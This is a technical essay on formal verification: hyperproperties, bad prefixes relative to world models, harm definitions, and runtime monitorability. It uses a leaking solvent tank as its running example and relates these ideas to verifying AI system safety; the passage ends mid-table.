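Computer security already had requirements that no single trace can satisfy or violate. One is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. Whether a trace is acceptable depends on what the system does without those commands. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) developed a general theory of such requirements. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Because the paper models a system as the set of its traces, a hyperproperty is the set of systems that a policy allows.

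For the plant, let T be the set of traces that the world model allows, some with the plant and some without it. Suppose the first state of each trace records whether the plant exists and the relevant natural conditions, which are the rock, the arsenic and the coming weather. The no-earlier rule then applies to every pair of traces in T that start from the same natural conditions but differ in whether the plant exists.

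Clarkson and Schneider replace the bad prefix with a finite set M of finite traces. They write M ≤ T if every trace in M is a prefix of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if and only if

∀T ∉ H: ∃M ≤ T: ∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ H.

If M never needs to contain more than k traces, H is k-safety. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety, and the no-earlier rule is 2-safety. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) proves that a requirement on every k traces is k-safety exactly when one can express it as a relation that finite prefixes refute, which justifies thinking of 2-safety rules as requirements on pairs of traces.

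Some hypersafety requirements have no fixed k. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, and nobody should be able to collect all of them across its runs. Showing a violation can take k traces. If the requirement covers every possible k, each violation can still be shown with a finite M, but no single number bounds the size of M for all violations.

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if every finite set of finite traces can be extended to a system in H. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. However slow the observed runs are, a further run with enough quick responses can bring the mean within the limit. The sooner-or-later rule is also hyperliveness, because contamination can follow every observed prefix. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that the 1985 decomposition carries over, so every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety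 and a hyperliveness requirement. For the plant, a mixed policy could combine the no-earlier rule with a limit on the mean delay between leak and pumping over all runs.

k-safety is useful in practice because ordinary proof methods work for it. Clarkson and Schneider show that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A verifier can therefore run the models with and without the plant side by side, under the same natural conditions, and look for an invariant. Here the invariant is "if the well has ever been contaminated in the copy with the plant, it has also been contaminated in the copy without it".

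A small change of wording can remove this advantage. Suppose the rule says that for every trace with the plant, *there is* a trace without it in which contamination comes at least as early. No finite set of observations can refute this rule, because a trace that satisfies it might still turn up. The two wordings agree in a deterministic model that covers both starting states, because it has only one trace without the plant for given natural conditions. Similarly, Clarkson and Schneider find that their version of noninterference is hypersafety among deterministic machines but not among all sets of traces.

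### Supplying the missing trace

The town sees only t, and any prefix of t is compatible with a u in which the well became contaminated just as early. One observed history therefore can't refute the no-earlier rule by itself. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new run, which is realistic for a computer program but not for an aquifer.

If the solvent is recognisable and nobody else in the region makes it, there is good evidence about where it came from. But that evidence relies on knowledge about the region that isn't in the trace, and it doesn't show that the well would otherwise have been clean in year 10.

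A world model can supply the missing trace. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) distinguishes traces that a monitor observes from traces that it constructs. A function called a generator takes the observed prefixes and returns a set of constructed ones. One example is secure multi-execution, an existing technique for detecting leaks of secrets, which runs a program a second time with default values in place of the secret inputs and compares the public outputs. The town can do the equivalent by running the groundwater model on the recorded rainfall with the plant removed. However, secure multi-execution reruns the real program, whereas the town can only run a model of the aquifer.

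Chalupa and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot that moves across a 10 × 10 grid towards a secret target. An outsider sees only which areas of the grid the robot passes through, and two runs with the same public instructions should look the same. With a generator that produced comparison runs, the monitor typically found a leak after one or two observed runs. Without the generator, it could need hundreds. For instructions more than nine areas long, it then found no leak within the limit of 2,048 runs, whereas only one run of the town can ever be observed.

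Chalupa and colleagues prove that a generator of constructed traces can soundly replace "every trace of the system" if it produces at least all the real ones. If a hydrologist is unsure when the arsenic would arrive, the generator should return a trace for each possible year. If the range is years 15 to 25, the well is clean in year 10 of every constructed trace, so the solvent has violated the no-earlier rule. If the range is years 5 to 25, arsenic has reached the well by year 10 in some constructed traces, which would clear the plant, but not in others, so the verdict is undecided. Testing the real well for arsenic later could narrow the range if the plant hasn't changed how the groundwater flows.

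Chalupa and colleagues also require that constructed traces only grow as the observed trace grows, so that new data never change the earlier parts. Hydrologists do change those parts when they recalibrate their models. A recalibration in year 12 may change what the model implies about year 8 without the plant, and a refutation based on the old version then no longer holds. A bad prefix in the 1985 sense is final, but when one prefix in a pair is constructed, revising the model can undo the refutation.

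The town could also remove the plant in different ways, by imagining that nobody built it, that human operators ran it, or that the tank leaked less. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a counterfactual statement is about the worlds most similar to the actual one. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, apply this idea to infinite traces and find that there may be no closest trace. Suppose the tank leaks every year forever, and we ask what would have happened if the leaks had eventually stopped. A trace in which they stop after year 200 is closer to the actual trace than one in which they stop after year 100, and stopping later always gives a closer one. Two alternatives can also be incomparable, such as one that removes only the leak in year 1 and one that removes only the leak in year 2.

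When there is no closest world, Lewis counts a counterfactual as true if some world meets its condition and has the stated consequence, and every closer world that meets the condition has the consequence too. Finkbeiner and Siber add operators for alternatives that cannot be ranked by closeness, and show that an algorithm can decide whether a given trace satisfies such a statement. Somebody must still choose which traces are possible and what makes them similar.

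### A formal definition of harm

A difference in the date of contamination isn't by itself a harm, since harm also involves somebody being worse off. On the simple counterfactual account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that this account fails when a second cause would have done the same harm. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on the simple account the heart attack didn't harm him.

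Their own definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine how some depend on others. For the plant, L = 1 if the tank leaks, A = 1 if arsenic is on its way, S = 1 if solvent contaminates the well, and N = 1 if arsenic contaminates a well that is still clean. The equations are S = L and N = A ∧ ¬S. An outcome variable O is "clean", "solvent" or "arsenic". In the actual case, L = A = S = 1 and N = 0, so O is "solvent".

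The definition of causation has three conditions. An event X = x, rather than X = x′, causes one outcome rather than another if:

- AC1: both X = x and the actual outcome occurred.
- AC2: changing X to x′, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have produced the other outcome.
- AC3: X contains no irrelevant parts.

If we only remove the leak, N becomes 1 and arsenic contaminates the well, so the well is still not clean. AC2 allows us to hold N at its actual value of 0. If we then change L to 0, the well is clean. The leak therefore caused "solvent" rather than "clean".

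Harm adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d. The event harms the town if:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: the event caused this outcome rather than one with higher utility.

Suppose a clean well is worth 1, either contamination is worth 0.3, and d is 1. Both conditions hold, so the leak harmed the town. The harm is strict if it also meets condition H3, that the actual outcome is no better than what would really have followed without the event. It does here, because the two contaminations have equal utility. If arsenic were worth only 0.1, the leak would have spared the town a worse outcome, and the harm would not be strict.

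The default separates harming somebody from merely failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but he had no reason to expect any. With the default set at "no clubs", H1 fails. If Batman had given Robin clubs every year, a higher default would be reasonable and H1 would hold. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where people disagree.

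*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor would then have done no harm by following the guidelines, even if the patient had a rare and terrible reaction, because the doctor took the default action. The same would be true of an AI system that ran the tank exactly to the industry standard if the tank still leaked. Richens and colleagues reply that in simple settings strict harm under the rival definition is essentially their own measure, taken over every possible default action and with a cut-off added. Listing more alternatives makes it easier for a modeller to find one that would have been better.

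### How a long delay strains the definition

With a delay of nine years between leak and contamination, the default is harder to choose. By year 25, arsenic would have been in the well for five years. If the default is clean drinking water, the leak is still harming the town, since AC2 allows us to hold the arsenic back. If the default is the water that nature would have provided, H1 fails from year 20 on and the harm lasted ten years. The default is similarly hard to choose for residents who moved to the town in year 8, when the risk was known and houses were cheap. Summing over residents is also a problem, because *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, shows that adding up everybody's expected harm can give inappropriate answers.

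A long delay also leaves time for other causes. Suppose a second company's tank leaks in year 5 and its solvent reaches the well in year 9. The well is already contaminated when the first plant's solvent arrives, so under the definition the second company caused the contamination. The leak in year 1 is the same in both cases, but whether it caused the contamination depends on what happens in later years. Other events add causes without replacing the leak. Nobody pumped by year 4, and in year 8 the council voted against a filter. Omissions count as causes under this definition, so the leak, the failure to pump and the vote may all have harmed the town, and a yes-or-no definition doesn't divide the responsibility among them.

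Dated variables, such as "the well is clean in year 10", remove some of the difficulty. The simple comparison then works, because without the leak the well would have been clean from year 10 to year 19. But Beckers and colleagues assume finitely many variables, so a model can have one for each year only up to some last year. They also note that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general. They expect this not to matter because the models will be small, but a model with several variables for each of fifty years is not small.

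*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) extends the underlying definition of causation to systems that run for ever. Under the extended definition, an effect that occurs on every trace of the system may have no actual cause on any of them. In a model where arsenic always reaches the well by year 20, "the well eventually becomes contaminated" may therefore have no cause, while "the well is contaminated by year 10" can have one.

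### Can anybody specify harm completely?

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that changing the definition cannot fully solve the problem, because complete specification is impossible for any system where harm is defined externally to its specifications. In the paper's information-theoretic argument, O is whether a case is truly harmful and I is the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young concludes that H(O) always exceeds I(O;I), so some harm always escapes the specification.

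By definition, however,

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I),

where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. The gap exists exactly when this remainder is above zero. If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that errs in 10% of cases, equally often in both directions, captures about 0.53 bits, and one that never errs captures the whole bit.

The argument therefore works only if an external standard must differ from the specification in some case, and it need not. Suppose the law defines contamination as more than 5 micrograms of solvent per litre, and the plant's specification copies that definition. The standard is external because the legislature sets it and the plant can't overrule it, but the specification's verdict matches it in every case. The impossibility result needs the further assumption that no specification could match the true standard, which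 is most of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

The added premise is still often plausible. Young discusses harms that people discover only years later, and these fit the plant well. If toxicologists find in year 15 that a supposedly harmless additive causes cancer, a specification from year 0 will not have mentioned it. But this is because people did not know about the danger in year 0, and a later specification can include the additive. Young also allows that physical harms may be easier to specify than others.

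*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues instead that a guarantee can be useful without a complete definition of safety, because developers can often specify conservatively which states a system may enter and which it must avoid in a particular context. They can write the performance requirements separately. In some designs, the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state, which doesn't require a general notion of safety.

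For the plant, the forbidden states could be those in which any solvent is outside the tank. The requirement is then G ¬r, which applies to single traces and involves no counterfactual or utility. It is stricter than the causal claim because it also forbids leaks that would never have reached the well. If the plant can affect the well only through leaks, G ¬r also implies the no-earlier rule, because without a leak the well is in the same condition as it would have been without the plant. Proving G ¬r is then enough to prove the no-earlier rule, even though that rule compares two traces.

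This approach depends mostly on the condition that leaks are the only path to harm, and for a more general AI system nobody may be able to list the paths. One commenter on the post calls it "risible" to claim that developers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another asks how anybody would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Persuasion has no boundary comparable to the wall of a tank, which solvent is either inside or outside. A specification for persuasion would therefore need some account of which influences are harmful, which would again require choosing a baseline.

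## When does the bad prefix end if the harm takes years to appear?

If we know nothing about how the world works, the bad prefix of G ¬c ends in the first year the well is contaminated. With a world model, we can place the end earlier, as soon as contamination is inevitable. At the plant, that happens at the end of year 4, five to nine years before anybody could find solvent in the water.

The 1985 definitions give the later date because they include every continuation, even one in which the solvent vanishes from the ground after year 4. No hydrologist would find that plausible, so it makes sense to consider only the continuations that a world model allows.

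### Bad prefixes relative to a model

Let M be the set of traces that the world model allows. A finite sequence α is a bad prefix for P relative to M if and only if α begins at least one trace in M and

∀β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ M ⇒ αβ ⊭ P.

In other words, no continuation of α lies in both M and P. If M contains every trace, this is the 1985 definition. α must begin a trace in M because the formula is trivially true of any history that the model excludes. Without this requirement, such a history would be a bad prefix for every property.

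For the plant, let M be the set of traces in which every leak contaminates the well 8 to 12 years later unless somebody pumps it out within 3 years, and nothing else contaminates the well. After the leak in year 1, somebody can still save the well by pumping in year 2, 3 or 4, so the prefix that ends with year 3 is not bad. If year 4 also passes without pumping, every continuation in M includes contamination in some year from 9 to 13, so the five-state prefix from year 0 to year 4 is bad relative to M. In the 1985 sense, the shortest bad prefix has between 10 and 14 states.

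This defines the point of no return logically, as the end of the shortest bad prefix relative to M. That point depends on the property, the model and the course of events, but not on whether anybody has noticed the leak.

The point where the bad prefix ends also doesn't depend on who is responsible for the harm. Suppose c covers arsenic as well as solvent, and arsenic reaches the well in year 20 of every trace in M. Then every trace in M violates G ¬c, so the bad prefix is the empty sequence, which ends before the plant has done anything. "Humanity never dies out" has the same problem relative to any model in which the universe runs out of usable energy. From here on, c stands for solvent alone, which avoids the problem in the plant example.

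The exact delay has no effect on when the relative bad prefix ends, as long as the solvent is certain to arrive. Year 4 would still be the point of no return if the solvent took anywhere from 8 to 500 years.

However, some models can make arrival certain only by limiting the delay. Suppose a model has finitely many states and consists only of rules about which state can follow which. If it sets no limit on the delay, the well can stay clean for any number of years after year 4. The model then also allows a trace in which the well stays clean forever, because every finite part of that trace obeys the rules, so no prefix that ends before the contamination is bad. To make arrival certain without a limit, the modeller has to add the liveness assumption that the solvent eventually arrives.

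### From real-time programs to monitors

The idea of judging a property relative to a condition comes from research on programs with deadlines. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time, without which a deadline might never pass. P is a safety property relative to M if every trace in M that violates P has a bad prefix relative to M.

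The thesis behind that paper, Henzinger (1991), *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, proves that a safety property relative to one condition is also a safety property relative to any stricter one. A stricter condition only removes continuations, so a bad prefix stays bad. Learning more about the world can therefore turn a liveness property into a safety property, but not the reverse, and it can make the bad prefix end earlier, but not later.

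Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, applied the idea to monitors, procedures that read a trace as it unfolds and report "violated", "satisfied" or "undecided". The world model becomes an assumption about which traces the monitor may encounter. They prove that for every property there is an assumption under which it is a safety property. The assumption they construct excludes every violating trace that has no bad prefix. For F d, "the owners eventually decommission the plant", this means assuming F d itself. Since every claim is a safety property relative to some model, the model needs independent support. The assumptions constructed in this proof are always liveness properties, so no finite record can refute them.

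Extra knowledge can even prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict. A property is monitorable if every possible prefix has a finite extension that settles whether the trace satisfies the property. Suppose, adapting one of Henzinger and Saraç's examples, that the town requires that the tank never leaks and that natural arsenic eventually disappears from the water for good. Without assumptions, this property is monitorable because a leak could occur at any time and would violate the requirement. If the monitor may assume that the tank never leaks, the verdict depends only on the arsenic, and no finite record can settle whether it disappears for good.

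A world model can also fill gaps in what a monitor observes. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, use a model of the monitored system to reason about its hidden and future behaviour. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, allow for imprecise or missing measurements and find that assumptions make the verdicts more precise.

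The method in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) also handles uncertainty about when an event happened. Suppose an inspector knows only that the single leak happened in year 1, 2 or 3, and that nobody has pumped since. If it happened in year 3, pumping would still help in year 6, so the monitor can't report "violated" until the end of year 6, although the point of no return may have passed two years earlier.

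If nobody detects the leak, the gap is wider. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) define the verdict by what an observer knows. A monitor reports a violation only if the property fails on every trace in the model that fits the observations. Clean samples from the well fit a trace with no leak, so the monitor stays undecided until the solvent arrives, even though the actual trace has had a bad prefix since year 4.

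### When the system has lost control of the outcome

Suppose the county owns the only pump. After the leak in year 1, the well may stay clean, because the county may pump in time. The prefix is therefore not yet bad relative to M. But the AI system can no longer ensure that the well stays clean.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, formalise this second kind of failure. They separate the inputs, which the environment chooses, from the outputs, which the system chooses. The complete behaviour of a system is then a tree that branches at every step on the possible inputs, with the system's response recorded at each node. A finite path ends in a violation starting node if every tree containing that path violates the property on some branch. A property is a reactive safety property if every system that violates it has such a node.

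Reactive safety properties include every safety property in the 1985 sense and some others. One of these others combines two requirements on a coffee machine. After each press of the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at its next step or eventually brew. After a press of the emergency button, it must stop brewing at once and forever. Because brewing has no deadline, the combined requirement isn't a safety property in the 1985 sense.

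If a machine delays brewing, however, somebody may press the emergency button first. The machine therefore fails its specification as soon as it answers a request with neither coffee nor a failure signal, even if nobody ever presses the button. Ehlers and Finkbeiner give the equivalent safety rule as "signal a failure after every request". This is slightly too strict, because a machine that brews at the very next step also meets both requirements.

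Suppose the plant's tank leaks only if the AI system overfills it. If the county owns the pump, the leak is a violation starting node, because every controller that lets the tank leak in year 1 has a branch on which the county doesn't pump and the solvent reaches the well. If the AI system can run its own pump, it can still guarantee clean water until the end of year 4.

| The prefix ends with | Bad in the 1985 sense? | Bad relative to M? | Can the system still guarantee clean water with its own pump? | And if the county owns the pump? |
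|---|---|---|---|---|
| year 0, no leak | no | no | yes | yes |
| year 1, the leak | no | no | yes | no |
| year 4, still no pumping | no | yes | no | no |
| the first contaminated year | yes | yes | no | no |

If corrosion could also open the tank at any time and the county owned the pump, no controller could guarantee clean water even in year 0.

Suppose the county does pump in year 2 and the well stays clean forever, so the trace satisfies G ¬c. The record up to year 1 still refutes the claim that the AI system guarantees clean water, because the outcome depended on the county. A review of outcomes alone would miss this failure.

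Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that a property is a reactive safety property exactly when one can check it by testing every run of the system against some ordinary safety property. When the county controls the pump, that ordinary property is G ¬r. A controller guarantees a clean well if and only if it never lets the tank leak, although G ¬r is stricter than G ¬c on a single trace. An algorithm can find such an equivalent safety property, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

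Control engineers use a similar notion, the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which a controller can no longer prevent failure. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, points out that a planner that only reacts to problems can't prevent a failure if it detects the problem after the vehicle has entered this set. A planner that anticipates problems can steer away beforehand. Whether the leaking plant is in this set in year 1 depends on who owns the pump.

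### Collapse when extinction is final

Under the 1985 definitions, even extinction does not refute the claim that civilisation recovers from every collapse, G (collapse → F recovery). Now suppose extinction is absorbing in M, meaning that once nobody is alive, nobody is alive in any later year. If extinction counts as a collapse and recovery requires people, a prefix that ends with extinction is bad relative to M.

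The claim is still not a safety property relative to M. A collapse that some people survive, but from which civilisation never recovers, also violates it. If M allows the survivors to recover in any century, no prefix of that trace is bad. For the trace to have a bad prefix, M needs a further rule, such as that a civilisation that hasn't recovered within 10,000 years never will. The same applies to the totalitarian takeover that Greaves discusses. A model in which the regime can never fall makes the takeover permanent from its first day, but it assumes something the observer in her example could not know.

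We can also use relative bad prefixes to define "unrecoverable". A collapse is unrecoverable from the moment no continuation in M contains a recovery. This definition is stricter than Ord's usage, which allows a remote chance of recovery, because a single continuation with a recovery, however improbable, keeps the prefix from being bad.

### Machine closure

Assuming that harm eventually ends can hide a bad prefix in a model. Suppose the town's modellers write two rules. The first is that if nobody pumps out a solvent leak within 3 years, the solvent reaches the well 8 to 12 years after the leak. The second is that a contaminated well stays contaminated, because nobody knows how to clean it. They then also assume that every contamination eventually ends, since in their experience towns always find a solution.

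Together, these assumptions exclude every trace with contamination, because the contamination would have to both last forever and end. They therefore exclude every trace in which a leak goes three years without pumping. A verifier could use this model to prove G ¬c for a plant with a leaking tank and no pump. The prefix that ends with year 4 is no longer bad relative to the model, because the model does not allow it.

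The model lacks machine closure. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, defines a safety property S and a liveness property L as machine closed if every finite sequence that satisfies S can be extended to a trace that satisfies both. In one of his examples, a number starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness condition is that the number is odd infinitely often. Multiplying by an even number once makes it even forever, so the liveness condition rules out multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although the step rule allows it. *Machine Closure* (2020), an online explanation, calls histories that satisfy S but can't continue to satisfy L "dead ends". At the plant, a leak followed by three years without pumping leads to a dead end.

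According to *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a reply on a mailing list for Lamport's specification language TLA+, a specification of how a system works must be machine closed, but in principle a specification of what it does need not be. A world model is the first kind, because it describes how solvent and people behave from one year to the next. An assumption about the distant future therefore shouldn't determine whether somebody pumps in year 3.

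Henzinger uses congruity, a generalisation of machine closure, and proves that every property has a congruous definition relative to any condition. For the faulty model, such a definition turns the hidden consequence into an explicit safety rule, "somebody pumps out every leak within 3 years", so a reviewer can ask who will do the pumping.

The modellers could also make the weaker assumption that a clean-up eventually happens if it stays possible without interruption. Lamport shows that assumptions of this form are machine closed with the step rules whenever they concern steps that the rules already permit. In the example, nobody can ever clean the contaminated well, so the weaker assumption does not require a clean-up. The trace with the unpumped leak is therefore back in the model, and its prefix up to year 4 is bad again.

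### When the model is wrong

A machine-closed model can still be false. Suppose the modellers believe that solvent either reaches the well within 5 years of a leak or gets stuck in clay. At the end of year 4, their model still allows the well to stay clean, so the prefix isn't bad relative to it. By the end of year 6, with the well still clean, the model implies that this leak will never do any harm. If the solvent arrives in year 10, the same sample shows that the requirement has been violated and that the model is false. The harm had actually become unavoidable in year 4, but until year 10 each clean sample seemed to confirm the model.

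Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, describe monitors that also check whether the trace follows the assumptions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a similar check, with a more conservative controller taking over if the data deviate from the model. In this example, the samples from the well don't deviate from the model until the harm has occurred. The check can help before then only if the model also predicts what happens earlier, such as how far the solvent has travelled by each year, and somebody measures it.

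The opposite error is to allow too much. According to the same post, a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which may include things that can't happen but must include everything that can. This is right for proving G ¬c, because the extra traces can only make the proof harder. A verdict of "inevitable" is also trustworthy, since an outcome that is certain in the larger model is certain in reality.

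But an overapproximation makes that verdict hard to reach. Suppose the model allows soil bacteria to break down all the solvent before it reaches the well, but no such bacteria actually live there. A single continuation with a clean well means the prefix at year 4 is no longer bad. Unless somebody tests the soil, the bad prefix again ends only when the contamination occurs.

If a permissive model puts hardly any limits on spills or on how solvent moves, even a routine delivery begins some trace that ends with a contaminated well. A critic can then say that almost anything the plant does might contaminate the well, but nobody can show that any particular action will. Bollig warns of a related problem with models in which several possible next steps represent the modeller's uncertainty. Requiring a property to hold on all their executions may be too strong, because some of those executions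 are impossible in reality.

Combining the models of experts who disagree has the same effect. Suppose one hydrologist thinks that pumping helps for 3 years after a leak, and another thinks it helps for 6. A model that includes every outcome either of them considers possible has no bad prefix until the end of year 7. If one thinks that the solvent always arrives and the other that it never does, each has a definite answer at the end of year 4, but the combined model gives none until further evidence excludes one of the views, and there may be no such evidence. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of a property that is monitorable under each of two assumptions, but not when the trace may satisfy either.

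The town could base its warnings on a second, deliberately pessimistic model that leaves out the bacteria and every other doubtful way of avoiding the harm. Under this model, the prefix is bad at the end of year 4, and a warning issued then is a false alarm if the bacteria exist. Even a correct warning comes after the last year in which pumping could have helped, so a warning meant to prevent the harm has to come before the prefix becomes bad.

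## Can a monitor see the violation, and can it act in time?

To save the well, a monitor has to notice the leak and get the pump running by the end of year 4. These are separate problems, because some requirements can be violated in ways that no monitor can ever report, and some violations are easy to report but impossible to stop.

### Three verdicts

Many monitors use LTL₃, a version of linear-time temporal logic that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart designed for finite observations. The verdict is "violated" if the history so far is a bad prefix, "satisfied" if it is a good prefix, and "undecided" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues explain that "undecided" means the history so far doesn't settle whether the complete trace satisfies or violates the requirement. It is not a third truth value, because every complete trace does one or the other.

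Suppose the tank leaks in year 1, nobody pumps, the well is contaminated from year 10 on, and the owners decommission the plant in year 20. A monitor that sees everything but has no world model gives these verdicts at the end of each year:

| Requirement | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬r | undecided | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| G ¬c | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
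| F d | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| (¬c) U d | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
| G (c → F ¬c) | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

G ¬c stays undecided for ten years, including the three in which pumping would still have helped, and it can never become satisfied.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on G (collapse → F recovery), for the same reason as in the last row of the table. After any history, an endless collapse would violate it and a recovery in every later year would satisfy it. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about "every request eventually gets an answer" and conclude that no runtime monitor will be useful for such a requirement.

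A monitor can compute its verdicts by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each state into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For (¬c) U d, a year with neither contamination nor decommissioning leaves the formula unchanged, decommissioning turns it into "true", and contamination before decommissioning turns it into "false". For G (c → F ¬c), a contaminated year adds the obligation F ¬c, and the next clean year removes it. The formula therefore always has one of two forms, with or without that obligation, and never becomes "true" or "false".

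The rewriting needs a simplifier that recognises every formula that is always true or always false. For example, "the tank leaks next year or it doesn't" is true today, although each half is still undecided. A monitor therefore can't work out the verdict on a long specification just by combining the verdicts on its parts.

Bauer and colleagues also proposed a variant that replaces "undecided" with a provisional answer, the one that would be right if the trace ended now. For G ¬c, the town would get the provisional answer "satisfied so far" every year from year 0 to year 9. For G (c → F ¬c), the answer depends only on the latest sample. If the well is contaminated every second year, the answer changes every year, although the requirement holds on the whole trace. Amjad and colleagues make the same criticism with the example of a light that flashes on and off.

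A more useful refinement separates years with an open obligation from years without one. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a tool that enforces security rules inside the Linux kernel. Its verdicts are "ok", "pending" (an obligation is still open) and "violated". With these verdicts, the town gets an early warning only if the requirement refers to an early event, such as a leak. Under the rule that somebody must pump within three years of a leak, year 0 is "ok" and year 1 is "pending". Under G ¬c, both years are "ok", because that formula doesn't mention leaks.

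A world model lets a monitor that sees the leak report "violated" earlier, at the end of year 4. It also makes "satisfied" possible for G ¬c. Suppose that in the model an empty tank can't leak, and that the owners empty the tank for good in year 20, after somebody pumped out every earlier leak in time. Every continuation in the model then has a clean well, so the monitor can report "satisfied".

### Which requirements are worth monitoring?

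Researchers disagree about what makes a requirement "monitorable". They usually credit Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks with the most permissive definition, which requires only one good or bad prefix. Amjad and colleagues call this weak monitorability and divide it into two overlapping classes. A property is bad monitorable if it has at least one bad prefix or if every trace satisfies it, and good monitorable if it has at least one good prefix or if no trace satisfies it.

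Every safety property is bad monitorable. If some trace violates the property, that trace has a bad prefix by definition, and if no trace does, the second condition applies. But bad monitorability is a weak guarantee, because one bad prefix may be of no use on any other trace. The combined requirement ((¬x) W m) ∧ G (collapse → F recovery) forbids both extinction before technological maturity and collapse without recovery. It is bad monitorable because early extinction violates it. Once humanity reaches maturity, only the second part remains undecided, and no later observation can settle it.

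Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Here, every history in which humanity has reached maturity without first dying out is ugly, so a monitor can never reach a verdict after that point. Under their definition, a property is monitorable only if it has no ugly prefixes. Every safety property passes this stricter test too. If some continuation of a history violates the property, following it for long enough produces a bad prefix. If no continuation does, the history is already good.

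Amjad and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy. Each class in the table is contained in the one above it, and each example fails the test in the next row.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly monitorable | some prefix is good or bad | no early extinction and no endless collapse |
| Monitorable in the sense of Bauer and colleagues | every prefix can be extended to a good or bad one | the owners eventually decommission the plant, or the tank never leaks |
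| Safety | every violating trace has a bad prefix | the well is never contaminated |
| Strongly monitorable | every trace has a good or bad prefix | the well is clean in year 10 |

Only the last class guarantees a verdict on every trace. It provably consists of the properties that are both refutable and confirmable. For G ¬c, a verdict remains possible until one is reached, but none is ever reached if the well stays clean.

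The word "monitorable" can also mislead somebody who wants to detect harm. F d is monitorable in the sense of Bauer and colleagues, because decommissioning could follow any history and would satisfy F d, but no monitor can ever report that F d has been violated. Combining infinitely many monitorable requirements can also produce one that is not monitorable. For every number i, "the well is clean in at least i years" is monitorable, and a monitor could confirm these claims one after another. Together they mean that the well is clean in infinitely many years, which is the same requirement as G (c → F ¬c).

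For harm, a better question is whether a monitor can report every violation of a requirement without ever raising a false alarm. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, call a requirement "violation monitorable" if a monitor can do this. They give a test based on the text of a formula in metric temporal logic, which allows time windows on the operators. The formula must first be written using only "until", "not" and "and". It is violation monitorable if every "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. If every such "until" stands under an even number, a monitor can instead report every case in which the formula is satisfied.

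- G ¬c is ¬(true U c). Its "until" stands under one negation, so a monitor can report every violation.
- F d is true U d. Its "until" stands under no negation, so a monitor can report every satisfaction.
- G (r → F k) is ¬(true U (r ∧ ¬(true U k))). The outer "until" stands under one negation and the inner one under two, so the formula fails both tests.

A three-year limit on the pumping exempts the inner "until", and the pumping rule becomes violation monitorable.

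### Faults that nobody sees directly

So far the monitor has seen everything. In practice the tank may be buried, so that the chemist only sees samples from the well. Bollig treats this as a problem of diagnosis, in which an observer tries to work out from visible events whether a hidden fault has occurred. As before, the observer knows this only if it is true on every trace in the model that fits the observations. A system is D-diagnosable if the observer always knows of a fault at most D steps after it happens. Write e for the hidden fault, K for "the observer knows that" and Xᴰ for "D steps later". The condition is then

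G (e → Xᴰ K (e has occurred)).

A weaker version, G (e → F K (e has occurred)), requires the observer to find out eventually but sets no limit.

Three of Bollig's example systems each produce routine readings forever if there is no fault. The fault also looks like a routine reading, and the systems differ in what follows it.

| System | Readings after the fault | When the observer knows | A leak of this kind |
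|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | one more routine reading, then a warning signal forever | within 2 steps | the solvent always reaches the well within 12 years |
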